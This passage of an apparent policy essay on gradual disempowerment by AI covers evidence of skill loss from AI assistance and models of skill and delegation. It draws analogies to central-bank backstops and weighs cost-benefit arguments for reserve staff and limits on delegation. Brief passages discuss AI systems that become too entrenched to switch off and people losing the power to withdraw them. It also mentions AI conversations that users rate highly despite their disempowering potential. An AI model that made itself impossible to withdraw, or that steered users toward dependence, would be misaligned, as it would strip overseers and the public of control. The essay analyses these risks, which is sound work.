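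Experiments with adults have had similar results. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software developers. Those who had an AI assistant for a coding task averaged 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who asked the AI for explanations instead of finished code did not show the same deficit. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their expertise. Among the 573 participants, those with ChatGPT did better on the tasks, but the researchers found no evidence that using it improved their ability to answer technical questions without it.

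*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of help from AI, people did worse on their own at arithmetic and reading comprehension, and gave up more often. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so this is better evidence of reduced effort than of lost skill, and the effect may wear off just as quickly.

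Not every study finds harm. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI. The results so far depend heavily on whether the AI does the task or helps the person do it. The usage figures in most surveys don't record this difference.

### A model of skill and delegation

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show where skill would settle if people delegated for decades. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate this with two equations. H is human skill and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the change in skill over time:

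dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Everything before the minus sign that precedes β is learning. People learn faster if they have some skill to build on (H + ε), if they still have a lot to learn (1 − H), and if they do more of the work themselves (1 − D). The learning rate is α, and ε is a small number, 0.01, for what education can give someone who starts with nothing. The last term is forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more. The second equation gives the change in delegation:

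dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy one another, and δ sets how strongly the average level of delegation, D̄, influences them. The factor D(1 − D) keeps the delegated share, D, between 0 and 1.

Learning becomes very slow as skill approaches zero, because there is little to build on. With the paper's baseline α of 0.05 and no delegation, someone with a skill of 0.5 gains about 0.013 per time step, about 25 times the 0.0005 gained by someone with no skill.

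Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different levels of AI capability. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while capability was below 0.80. It was 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They therefore place a critical threshold at about 0.85, beyond which a small improvement in AI leads to a collapse in human skill. They describe the collapse as practically irreversible and say a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

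The equations don't support the claim about centuries. If people with no skill stop using AI altogether, the first equation with the baseline values gives about 92 steps until they reach a skill of 0.5. The paper gives a recovery time of about 78 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another, but the larger figure ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. Losing the skill takes about as long. At the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, people who delegate everything fall from full skill to 0.05 in about 100 steps.

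The model's second equation, which governs delegation, traps people. With the baseline values, delegation falls only if human skill exceeds the AI's capability by more than the share of tasks already delegated. If capability is 0.9 and people delegate a fifth of their work, their skill would have to exceed 1.1, but the scale ends at 1. People could relearn the skill, but they would never choose to. This is more hopeful than being unable to relearn it, because a rule that made them practise could break the trap.

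### How far the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate separately for education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, each time to a single data point, which almost any declining curve can pass through. For endoscopists, they spread the 21% relative fall in Budzyń's study over 12 weeks and got a rate of 0.02 per week. Okumura's study would have given a rate of about zero. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test of awareness as a 38% fall in average skill.

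The researchers also fitted the first equation to school maths scores from 15 countries (102 data points), with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The equation accounts for about 95% of the variation with only three parameters. But the researchers concede that these data cannot establish what caused the scores to fall, and internet use is very different from delegating work to AI. The fit also provides no evidence about the threshold, which depends on how people decide to delegate, because they took delegation from the data instead of the second equation.

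The measure of capability is another weak point. Park and colleagues divide a model's score on tests such as the American medical licensing exam and the bar exam by an expert's score, and cap the result at 1. By this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. A regulator who took the threshold literally would have to conclude that AI crossed it more than three years ago, and could learn little more from the measure because it stops at 1. Passing a licensing exam is also much easier than doing a doctor's job, and Park and colleagues accept that their values are upper bounds.

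They acknowledge as the main limitation that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model. Studies of endoscopists conflict, so even the decay rates deserve less confidence than this implies.

### One day a week without AI

The model is more useful for comparing policies. Park and colleagues simulated a rule requiring people to do a fixed share of their work without AI. They set AI capability at 0.90 and assumed the AI was also unavailable 5% of the time.

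| Share of work that people must do without AI | Average skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The paper emphasises that practising 20% of the time, or one day in a five-day week, leaves people with 92% more skill than no practice, but that comparison is with a very low base. The simulated people started at about 0.8 and would still lose more than half of their skill. Only the 40% rule keeps them above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience.

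A regulator should trust the direction of this result more than the numbers. Practice also protected the students who had to work through problems with the AI tutor, and the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots do more manual flying. To find out how much practice is needed, a health regulator could randomly assign endoscopists to one, two or three days a week without AI and compare their unaided detection rates after a year. The kind of practice also matters, because if Casner and colleagues are right, a pilot who practices steering by hand with the map display on is rehearsing the skill that was least at risk.

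### When a profession stops training beginners

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its staff do, because people retire. Suppose a profession has 1,000 specialists, evenly spread over 40-year careers, so that 25 retire each year. Training takes ten years, and each trainee needs one specialist as a supervisor throughout. AI takes over the beginners' work, and the profession stops taking trainees. The table shows what happens if the profession later resumes training and trains as many people as it can, in ten-year rounds.

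| Years without trainees | Specialists left | Of these, still working ten years later | Years needed to get back to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 750 | 500 | 10 |
| 20 | 500 | 250 | 30 |
| 30 | 250 | 0 | No recovery without outside teachers |

The loss passes through all three degrees of irreversibility, even though every specialist remains fully skilled until retirement. After 20 years, half the specialists are still working and the profession looks healthy, but it would already need a generation to recover. Even in the last row, recovery may still be possible. Specialists from abroad could teach, retired ones could return, and a good AI tutor might replace a human supervisor for part of the training. But relying on an AI tutor would be of little use if the profession had to recover its skills because the AI had failed or people no longer trusted it.

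The 2026 evidence on whether employers are employing fewer beginners is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes.

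Even at the American figure, a profession would not follow the path in the table. A profession that permanently took in 19% fewer beginners would shrink from 1,000 specialists to 810 over 40 years and could still train their successors. The danger comes from a near-complete stop in the intake of beginners, which none of the three studies found.

Employment figures could look healthy while fewer people become skilled, because a junior who has a job may still not be learning it. David Autor, an economist at MIT, warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*. An editorial that Calafiore (2026) cites in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* raises a similar worry about medical trainees, warning that AI could become a crutch that hides their lack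 of skill until someone removes it. A regulator would therefore learn more about skill by testing third-year trainees without AI than by counting how many trainees there are.

### The reversibility threshold

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar idea to governments. It proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which an institution cannot rebuild its human expertise through normal processes. Rebuilding might still be technically possible, but it would cost so much for so long that a rational institution would keep paying for AI instead.

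In Sahoo's model, capacity means an institution's ability to question and change what AI systems recommend. Each year it shrinks by a fraction:

lost fraction = 0.08 × share of decisions made without human deliberation + 0.09 if the capacity goes unused

Sahoo estimates that institutions reach the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after anything from 8 to 50 years with other erosion rates. But the date depends on how much capacity is left at that point, and the paper never gives a value for this. A government that delegates everything and never uses its own capacity loses 17% of what remains each year. It has half left after about 4 years, a tenth after about 12 and 3% after about 19, and the point of no return could be any of these levels.

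The equation also has no term for rebuilding. Capacity can only fall or stay level, so the model assumes irreversibility instead of demonstrating it. The supporting data are also poor. Sahoo describes $150 billion of spending on prevention in 2007 as about 86% of the US federal budget, when it was closer to 5%. Sahoo also supports a claim about monthly losses of cognitive skill by citing *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which concerns short-term memory and argues against decay over time.

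The concept is better than the model. Like the second equation of Park and colleagues, it attributes the trap to what people will choose to pay for rather than what they are able to learn. A regulator could therefore track replacement cost, with each office updating its estimate at every review of delegation. If the estimate rises from one year's budget to five years' budget, the office is approaching a practical point of no return, even if nobody can say exactly where that point is.

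### Skills that nobody misses

One view is that people usually lose a skill because they have gained a better tool, and that the loss matters little. Many people can no longer do long division in their heads, and few of them mind. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, but most would not give it up. Patients may well benefit from this kind of exchange. Calafiore reports on a study of 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' facilities, in which detection of adenomas rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI became available and fell slightly elsewhere.

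Park and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that calculators are harmless because arithmetic is such a small part of thinking. They roughly estimate that calculators cover about 1% of cognitive tasks, compared with 80% for AI in 2030. In a version of their model with two skills, people who put the time they saved on one skill into the other ended up slightly more capable overall, but only as long as AI was bad at the second skill. The objection is therefore right about most tools so far, but it gets weaker as AI takes on more kinds of work.

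Calculators are also safe for reasons the model leaves out. One can break without affecting the others, a replacement costs a few dollars, and a user can catch a gross error with a rough estimate. A tax office whose assessors have all left cannot check a doubtful assessment, and if its AI supplier fails, neighbouring offices may lose it too.

Regulators only have reason to protect the skills that people need to catch AI's mistakes, to keep essential services running without it, or to teach their successors. A tax office could let its staff forget how to add up a return by hand but still have a group of assessors decide difficult cases without AI every week, which would also preserve the option of returning work to people later.

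## Lenders of last resort and the lack of an equivalent

A tax office that keeps some human assessors in practice has a small reserve of skilled staff if its AI system fails. Banks also keep reserves, and if these run out, a central bank can lend them more. No institution provides similar backup for offices and companies that depend on AI. How much this matters depends on what a central bank's emergency loans can do.

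### How a central bank stops a run

A bank promises to repay most deposits on demand but keeps only a small part of the money in cash and lends out the rest. If depositors start to doubt the bank, they have reason to withdraw quickly even if it is sound, because those who withdraw first get all their money and those who wait may not.

Suppose a bank has 10 in cash, 90 in good loans, deposits of 95 and capital of 5. Depositors withdraw 30, so the bank needs another 20 immediately. It can sell loans quickly at a 20% discount or borrow from the central bank. The table leaves out interest.

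| | Sells loans | Borrows from the central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cash raised | 20 | 20 |
| Loans left | 65 | 90 |
| Deposits left | 65 | 65 |
| Owed to the central bank | 0 | 20 |
| Capital left | 0 | 5 |

A bank that has to sell its assets in a hurry can lose all its capital even if all its borrowers were going to repay. An emergency loan prevents this because the bank still has its assets and lacks only cash. A central bank can supply that cash immediately because its own debts are money, as Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, explains in *The lender of last resort and modern central banking*. He adds that this works only while people trust the money to hold its value. Depositors also have less reason to run if they know that the central bank will lend.

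The standard rule for last-resort lending comes from Walter Bagehot, an English journalist who wrote after London's 1866 banking crisis. As Tucker (2024) restates it, a central bank should make clear that it will lend early and without limit to sound firms, against good collateral and at a higher interest rate than normal.

### Illiquid or insolvent

Bagehot's rule covers only sound firms because a loan can help a bank that is short of cash (illiquid) but not one whose assets are worth less than its debts (insolvent). Lending to an insolvent bank can even do harm, as an example from Tucker shows. A bank has assets of 100 and debts of 99, and then 10 of the assets turn out to be worthless. If it closes now, its creditors share 90 and recover about 91% of their money. If the central bank instead lends it 30 against its safest assets, the bank can use the money to repay the creditors who leave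 first. The central bank later recovers its 30 from the collateral, but the remaining creditors are owed 69 and share only 60, or about 87%.

In a crisis it is hard to tell which kind of bank needs help. HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), two of Britain's largest banks, were running out of money in October 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed. *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012) describes how the Bank of England secretly rescued them. For a 2% fee, it lent them Treasury bills, which they could easily turn into cash, against mortgages and other loans that were harder to sell. It also lent RBS dollars, and total lending peaked at £61.5 billion on 17 October. The two banks handed over more than £100 billion of collateral, according to the National Audit Office (2009), Britain's public spending watchdog. They had repaid everything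 by mid-January 2009.

Plenderleith concludes that without the loans HBOS would very probably have had to close within days. But the loans did not give either bank the capital it needed. The Bank of England's lending kept them going until that capital arrived, mainly from the government. The National Audit Office put the Treasury's net spending on bank shares and loans to banks, including the earlier rescue of Northern Rock, at about £117 billion. Finance therefore has two backstops. A central bank can create money to cover a shortage of cash, and a government can supply capital when the losses are real. Somebody still has to bear those losses, and in 2008 much of that risk fell on taxpayers.

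### What the backstop costs

A lender of last resort has a drawback even if every loan is repaid. A bank that expects help has less reason to keep cash, and its creditors have less reason to check how it is run. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Thomson Hankey, a former governor of the Bank of England, made this complaint in Bagehot's day.

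Charging a high interest rate helps, but Tucker argues it is not enough. A rate high enough to remove the temptation would also make banks more reluctant to ask for help, since borrowing from the central bank already looks like a sign of trouble. Regulators therefore also make banks hold more capital and liquid assets than they would choose to. So some of the rules that people now want to adapt for AI exist partly to control the side effects of a backstop that AI does not have.

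### What an AI backstop would have to supply

An institution that loses an AI system may need, within days, many people who can do the system's work. No authority can create trained workers on demand. If a country suddenly needs 10,000 tax assessors and its colleges train 500 a year, filling the posts will take 20 years, whatever salary the government offers.

Skilled people are more like foreign currency than like a central bank's own money, because they can't be created on demand. The Bank of England could not create the dollars it lent to RBS. Plenderleith recommends that the Bank keep its agreements with other central banks, which let it obtain foreign currency in an emergency. Similarly, a government that needs radiologists must already have them or be able to borrow them. As with the staffing agency in the earlier example, borrowing fails if everyone needs help at once.

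Software can be copied in minutes, unlike human skill, so a government could keep a spare AI model on its own computers and offer it to any hospital or agency whose supplier had failed. This would be the closest equivalent to a lender of last resort, though the government would need enough computing power to run the model for everyone who needed it at once. It would also leave people as dependent on AI as before.

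### Three kinds of failure

Whether a spare model would help depends on what has gone wrong. When an AI service goes down, its customers are in much the same position as an illiquid bank. The model still exists, so customers need help only until the service returns. A second supplier, a spare model or a few days of manual work may be enough.

An unsafe AI system is more like an insolvent bank than an illiquid one, because waiting will not fix it. Suppose a benefits agency discovers that its model wrongly refuses 200 of the 10,000 claims it decides each day, and that a safe replacement will take six months. If staff can decide only 1,000 claims a day, switching the model off leaves 9,000 people a day without an answer, so the agency will probably leave it on. If staff can decide 8,000, they can take the urgent claims first, and switching the model off becomes realistic. A spare model would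 help only if it lacked the same fault, and models trained on similar data may well share it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same trap in general terms. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find this very hard to do because it has no workable alternative. Bank supervisors faced a similar problem when the only alternative to a rescue was a chaotic bankruptcy, which tempted them to pretend that an insolvent bank was merely short of cash. Tucker expects authorities to find it easier to refuse such banks now that they can wind them down in an orderly way. Similarly, officials would find it easier to withdraw an unsafe AI system if staff could take over its work.

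Gradual disempowerment could lead to a worse failure, in which people no longer have enough influence to order a withdrawal. Reserve staff might be ready, but nobody who wanted to use them would have the power to call them in. Finance has no real counterpart. In 2008, the British finance minister authorised the emergency loans and the Treasury bought shares in the banks, and both kept their authority even as the banks were failing. The nearest comparison may be a country whose currency people no longer trust, since its central bank can print money without helping anyone. Even then, the government can adopt a new currency or borrow abroad. A society that had lost control of its government would have no such outside help, so it would have to act before that point, for example by making sure that officials regularly overrule AI systems.

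### Manual fallback in practice

Companies have already had to manage without their computers at short notice, mostly after cyberattacks. The systems they lost were generally not AI, but the cases show whether people can take over work they had handed to machines.

In March 2019, hackers locked thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay. In *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, an article for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, Briggs (2019) reports that staff worked with pen and paper in the first days and that some plants ran machines by hand. Retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back. According to BTW Media, the company's energy business soon reported normal operations, while the division that makes shaped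 aluminium parts suffered most. The head of that division said in Norsk Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* that workarounds had brought output very close to normal. The attack still cost the company about $71 million.

Ukrainian electricity companies recovered faster. On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of three regional distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC and the cybersecurity training organisation SANS. The attackers also wiped control computers to slow the repair. SANS reports that staff restored power within three to six hours by going to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. But two months later the companies were still running their networks under restrictions, and SANS warned that utilities with more automation might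 not be able to restore power manually.

Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast, had a weaker reserve. After a ransomware attack in 2021, it ran some sections by hand, but its chief executive told the Senate that many of the older workers who knew how to do this had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. BIC Magazine describes them as mostly retired or dead. The company decided it would be quicker to pay the ransom and restart the computerised controls.

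Norsk Hydro could draw on retired volunteers who had learned the work before it was computerised. Any organisation that automates has such a reserve at first but loses it within a generation, as Colonial largely had, and a firm that has always relied on AI never has one. Manual fallback has therefore worked partly because of skills that nobody was paying to maintain, so these cases are an optimistic guide to later ones.

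Deliberately keeping a reserve can be expensive. In the earlier hospital example, reading all the scans by hand would cost $100,000 a day, so enough staff to read 80% of them would cost about $29 million a year if those staff did nothing else. By contrast, a central bank's promise to lend costs very little until a bank needs the money, and the borrower then pays a fee. The hospital could recover some of its costs by having the reserve staff check part of the AI's work, which would also keep them in practice.

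Armed forces sometimes pay for this kind of reserve. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Teaching a course is much cheaper than keeping a second workforce, and the academy could still find people who knew the subject. The US Navy has not had to fight a war without satellites since then, so the course's value in such a war is untested.

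Outages of cloud and AI services have mostly been too short to test such reserves. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted many websites and apps for much of the day. Amazon's engineers had to intervene manually because the automated system could not repair itself. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. An office that relied on one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

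### Prevention has to do more

Mehta concludes that the lack of a backstop raises the stakes for prevention, and some simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a failure has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost 100, but a backstop would reduce the cost to 20. The expected loss is 5% of 20, or 1 a year. Without the backstop, the chance of failure has to fall to 1% to keep the expected loss the same:

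required chance = original chance × (cost with the backstop / cost without it)

AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort, and the more effective one would have been, the more prevention has to achieve. If AI failures were otherwise as likely and as damaging as bank failures, a regulator who copied a bank rule without making it stricter would therefore make it too weak for AI.

A central bank can create money after a run begins, but reserve staff must be available before the AI system fails. The emergency procedures that Paech recommends would settle who calls in which staff, but would not supply them. A regulator should therefore ask an institution to show that it can cover the work before delegating it, while the people who know how to do it are still there. If no reserve could cover the work, the regulator would have to limit the delegation.

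### Does the lack of a backstop make people careful?

An optimist might reply that without a backstop there is at least no moral hazard. A hospital that knows nobody will rescue it has good reason to keep its radiologists. Some economists make the same argument about banks and would abolish central banks so that banks have to look after themselves.

Tucker has two answers to the argument that banks would take less risk without emergency loans, and both apply to AI. First, much of the damage from a bank failure falls on people outside the bank, so even a bank that expects no help takes too much risk. Similarly, a hospital that dismisses its radiologists saves their salaries, but its patients suffer when the AI fails. Second, Tucker expects that governments would still bail out banks with public money. They might have to do so more often, because without emergency loans more banks would have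 to sell assets cheaply and become insolvent.

If all of a country's hospitals relied on one AI company and it was failing, the government would probably pay to keep it running. If the company's system was unsafe, the government might still let hospitals use it. AI companies and hospitals can foresee this, so they may take more risk even though nobody has promised them anything. They also wouldn't face the fees, collateral requirements and rules that limit moral hazard in banking.

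A badly designed backstop could make matters worse, as the optimist argues. If a country kept a national reserve of radiologists, hospitals would be tempted to dismiss their own. Insurers deal with the same problem by leaving customers with part of the risk. A health regulator could require each hospital to cover the first five days of an outage with its own staff, and charge hospitals more for access to the reserve if they kept fewer radiologists.

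## Costs and benefits when the harm is not monetary

A rule that makes hospitals keep reserve radiologists costs money every year, and whoever pays will ask what they get for it. Bank regulators' standard way to answer that question is to estimate how much output a country can expect to save by having fewer banking crises, and compare this with the output it gives up because stricter rules make loans more expensive.

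### How the sum works for banks

The yearly benefit of a capital rule is

benefit = fall in the yearly probability of a crisis × output lost in a crisis

Suppose a stricter rule lowers the annual probability of a crisis from 4.5% to 3%, and a crisis costs 60% of one year's GDP. The expected benefit is 1.5% of 60%, or 0.9% of GDP a year. If more expensive credit reduces output by 0.1% a year, the rule is easily worth adopting.

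A loss of 60% is a total over many years, not a 60% fall in output in one year. If output stays 3% below its earlier path forever, and economists discount future losses at 5% a year, the losses add up to 3% divided by 5%, or 60% of a year's GDP.

The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) applied this method to the planned Basel III rules. The median crisis loss was 19% of GDP in studies that assumed output eventually catches up with its old path, 158% in studies that allowed for permanent damage, and 63% across all comparable studies. To estimate the yearly probability of a crisis, the Committee averaged six models, some fitted to past crises and others simulating how banks fail together. The average was 4.6% when banks have capital of 7% of risk-weighted assets, and 3.0% at 8%.

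The Committee estimated the cost by assuming that banks would raise loan rates enough to keep shareholders' returns at the historical average of almost 15%. Each extra percentage point of capital then adds 0.13 percentage points to loan rates. This lowers output by 0.09% in the median of 13 economic models, whose results ranged from 0.02% to 0.35%. The Committee thought its method probably overstated the cost, since investors should accept lower returns from safer banks.

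The table uses the Committee's figures to calculate the yearly benefit of each step, as a share of GDP. Each step costs about 0.09%.

| Rise in capital ratio | Fall in crisis probability | Benefit if a crisis costs 19% | Benefit if it costs 63% | Benefit if it costs 158% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 1.6 points | 0.30% | 1.01% | 2.53% |
| 9% to 10% | 0.5 points | 0.10% | 0.32% | 0.79% |
| 10% to 11% | 0.4 points | 0.08% | 0.25% | 0.63% |
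| 12% to 13% | 0.2 points | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.32% |
| 14% to 15% | 0.1 points | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.16% |

More capital is worth its cost up to a ratio of about 10% if crises do only temporary damage, about 13% under the middle estimate of the damage, and beyond 15% if the damage is large and permanent. The Committee concluded that regulators had considerable room to raise requirements, but it did not name a best ratio.

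### Why the estimates differ

Later estimates of the best capital ratio differ widely. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reviewed 14 estimates published since 2015. Converted to a common definition of capital, they range from 9–11% of risk-weighted assets in a study of many countries to 25–60% in a study of Sweden.

The studies differ on how much damage crises do, how much it costs banks to raise capital, and how far other reforms have already reduced the danger. Method also affects the estimates. Five studies, with estimates between 9.4% and 16%, used models of the whole economy. Economists usually solve these models by approximating around normal conditions, so the models tend to understate rare disasters. But no single cause explains the spread, since the study with an estimate of 9–11% also assumed high crisis costs.

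Estimates of how much capital banks need depend heavily on how backstops are treated. In 2015 the Bank of England judged that a credible way to wind down failing banks would reduce the capital banks needed by about 5 percentage points, or £95 billion.

In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its system-wide capital benchmark from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. It attributed the change to better risk measurement and the declining importance of some banks. Its estimate of the economically best range did not change, and the new evidence on costs if anything supported more capital, because the gap between what banks pay shareholders and what they pay lenders seems to have narrowed. The Bank estimated that current requirements are worth about £15 billion of GDP a year compared with those before the 2008 crisis, or more than £500 per household. The cuts it proposed in November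 2026 would lower requirements by about half a percentage point, to the new benchmark. The Bank warned that going much further would put stability and growth at risk (Morningstar, *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements*, 2026).

### Are such sums reliable?

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (Coates, 2015) examined six financial rules, including Basel III's capital requirements, and concluded that nobody could put precise and reliable numbers on their costs and benefits. John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, thinks regulators should not pretend otherwise. In a later reply to critics, he compared the financial rules with one requiring rear-view cameras in minivans. Researchers can test how often drivers with a camera avoid hitting a child, and drivers have few ways to undo the benefit. But banks and investors change their behaviour in response to a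 rule, and no experiment can show in advance how a whole market will react. *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (Cochrane, 2014) argues that political reactions also determine much of a rule's costs and benefits.

Posner and Weyl (2015) argue in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* that a regulator can't avoid estimating a rule's benefits. If it raises the capital requirement by one percentage point at a cost of 0.09% of GDP, and a crisis costs 63% of GDP, it must believe that the rule lowers the yearly probability of a crisis by at least 0.14 percentage points. Publishing the calculation lets others check that belief. They see uncertainty as a reason to fund more research. They also argue that finance is unusually well suited to cost-benefit analysis, because markets produce a lot of data and nearly all the gains and losses are in money.

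Coates is right about precision, because the estimates still range from about 9% to 60% after more than a decade of further research. But all 14 are consistent with the Bank of England's benchmark or higher, which is evidence against much lower requirements. Regulators can therefore use Posner and Weyl's approach to decide whether to raise or lower requirements, but not to set the exact ratio.

The two sides agree on one practical point, that courts should not yet be judging these calculations.

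### MetLife v. FSOC

A year later, an American court did decide a case on costs. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which can place a nonbank company under stricter supervision if the company's distress could threaten the financial system. In 2014 the council chose MetLife, a large life insurer, for this supervision, and MetLife sued.

In March 2016 a federal district judge in Washington cancelled the decision. The judge found that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and that it had refused to consider what the extra regulation would cost the company. The law let the council weigh any risk-related factors it considered appropriate, and the judge reasoned that cost was one of them because a large enough expense could weaken MetLife.

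The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court ruled on the reasoning. In guidance adopted in 2019, the council promised to do a cost-benefit analysis and assess how likely distress was. It removed both promises in 2023.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it required the council to consider costs but not to calculate them fully in dollars. A regulator that limited delegation to AI under a similarly worded law would still have a weak case. The companies could give the judge an estimate of lost productivity, while the regulator would have no record from which to estimate the likelihood of gradual disempowerment and no accepted figure for the harm. A legislature could reduce this problem by specifying in the law which harms count and how much evidence the regulator needs.

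### When the harm looks like a gain

Applying the bank formula to gradual disempowerment requires an estimate of lost output. But in relative disempowerment, people lose influence while the economy grows, so that estimate may be negative.

Suppose a country's GDP is 100 today and would be 130 in twenty years with a limit on delegation to AI. Without the limit, GDP would be 160 and households would be richer, but voters and officials could no longer change most of what the government does. Measured by GDP, the loss from disempowerment is 130 minus 160, or −30. If the limit makes disempowerment 10 percentage points less likely, its measured benefit is 10% of −30, or −3, and a limit that reduced the probability further would have an even lower measured benefit.

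This is a different problem from not knowing the price of something. Posner and Weyl point out that environmental regulators have no plausible way to value the survival of a rare insect. An analyst can still list the insect's survival as a benefit of protecting a forest and leave the amount blank. Readers can see the blank, and better research might fill it. A GDP calculation omits the loss of influence entirely and counts the growth that comes with it as a benefit, so more accurate GDP figures would not reveal the loss.

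The harm from a credit boom eventually shows up in GDP, because the crash lowers output, but a slow drift may never cause such a drop.

Replacing GDP with household consumption would solve part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which almost all activity might serve AI operations, such as building vast computing facilities for purposes that mean nothing to people. GDP would include those facilities, while household consumption would not. If people could no longer afford food or energy, consumption would fall, reflecting the harm. But in the milder case, investments or a basic income might let people consume more than ever, so household consumption would show a gain, as GDP would.

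An analyst therefore has to count influence separately from income, and then decide how much income it is worth giving up to keep it.

### What a limit would cost

A strict ceiling on delegation to AI could sacrifice a lot of output. Suppose delegation would add half a percentage point to growth every year, and the ceiling would halve that. After twenty years, output would be about 5% lower than without the ceiling. That loss is more than 50 times the Basel Committee's estimate of the output lost when banks' capital ratios rise by one percentage point. Bank capital passes the cost-benefit test easily because it provides protection at a low cost, which might not be true of a ceiling on delegation.

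Measuring the benefits as a percentage of GDP would also understate how much many of them matter to people. If an AI system decides welfare claims in a day and officials need six weeks, a claimant without savings may care much more about being paid this week than about who approved the claim. A patient may prefer an AI's diagnosis to a doctor's if it is more accurate. People already give up influence to get better results or save time. For example, few want to vote on interest rates. People could understand exactly what influence they were losing to AI and still prefer the benefits, and a regulator who overruled them would also be reducing their influence.

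The best reply is that influence helps people obtain the benefits. A population that gave up its influence in return for a basic income might have no way to object if the income later shrank, so even someone who cares only about living standards has a reason to keep some influence. But this argument supports keeping only enough influence to protect living standards, and that may be much less influence than people have today.

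A requirement to keep reserve staff would forgo far less than a ceiling, since it forbids no delegation.

### Asking people what influence is worth

Economists often value things that have no market price by asking people what they would pay for them. A survey might ask households how much extra tax they would accept to keep human officials in charge of benefit decisions. If 30 million households would each pay $40 a year, the benefit is valued at $1.2 billion a year, and a rule that costs less than that passes a cost-benefit test.

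The survey question has to be about the whole country's influence, because one person's influence is worth very little. Suppose each of 10 million voters would sell their vote for $20, knowing that one vote hardly ever decides an election. A buyer could then take over the government for $200 million, even if every seller would have paid far more than $20 to prevent that. Coates notes that Cass Sunstein, a prominent supporter of cost-benefit analysis, also accepts that its role is limited when people's choices affect others and such surveys are hard to use.

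A more serious objection is that AI may change the preferences the survey measures. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. After twenty years of relying on AI for advice, people might sincerely answer that influence is worth nothing to them. They might have learned from experience that they don't need it or forgotten what it was for, and their answers would not show which. Surveying people now avoids this problem, but they would have to price the loss of something they have never been without.

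### Break-even analysis

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for cases where a regulator can estimate the cost of a rule but not its benefit. The regulator works out how bad the harm would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost:

required harm = yearly cost of the rule / fall in the yearly probability of the harm

The table applies this to a permanent loss of self-government. The assumed cost is 0.2% of GDP a year for a rule requiring reserve staff and 5% for a strict ceiling. The harm is measured in years of GDP.

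| Fall in yearly probability | Required harm, reserve staff | Required harm, ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 years | 5 years |
| 0.1 points | 2 years | 50 years |
| 0.01 points | 20 years | 500 years |

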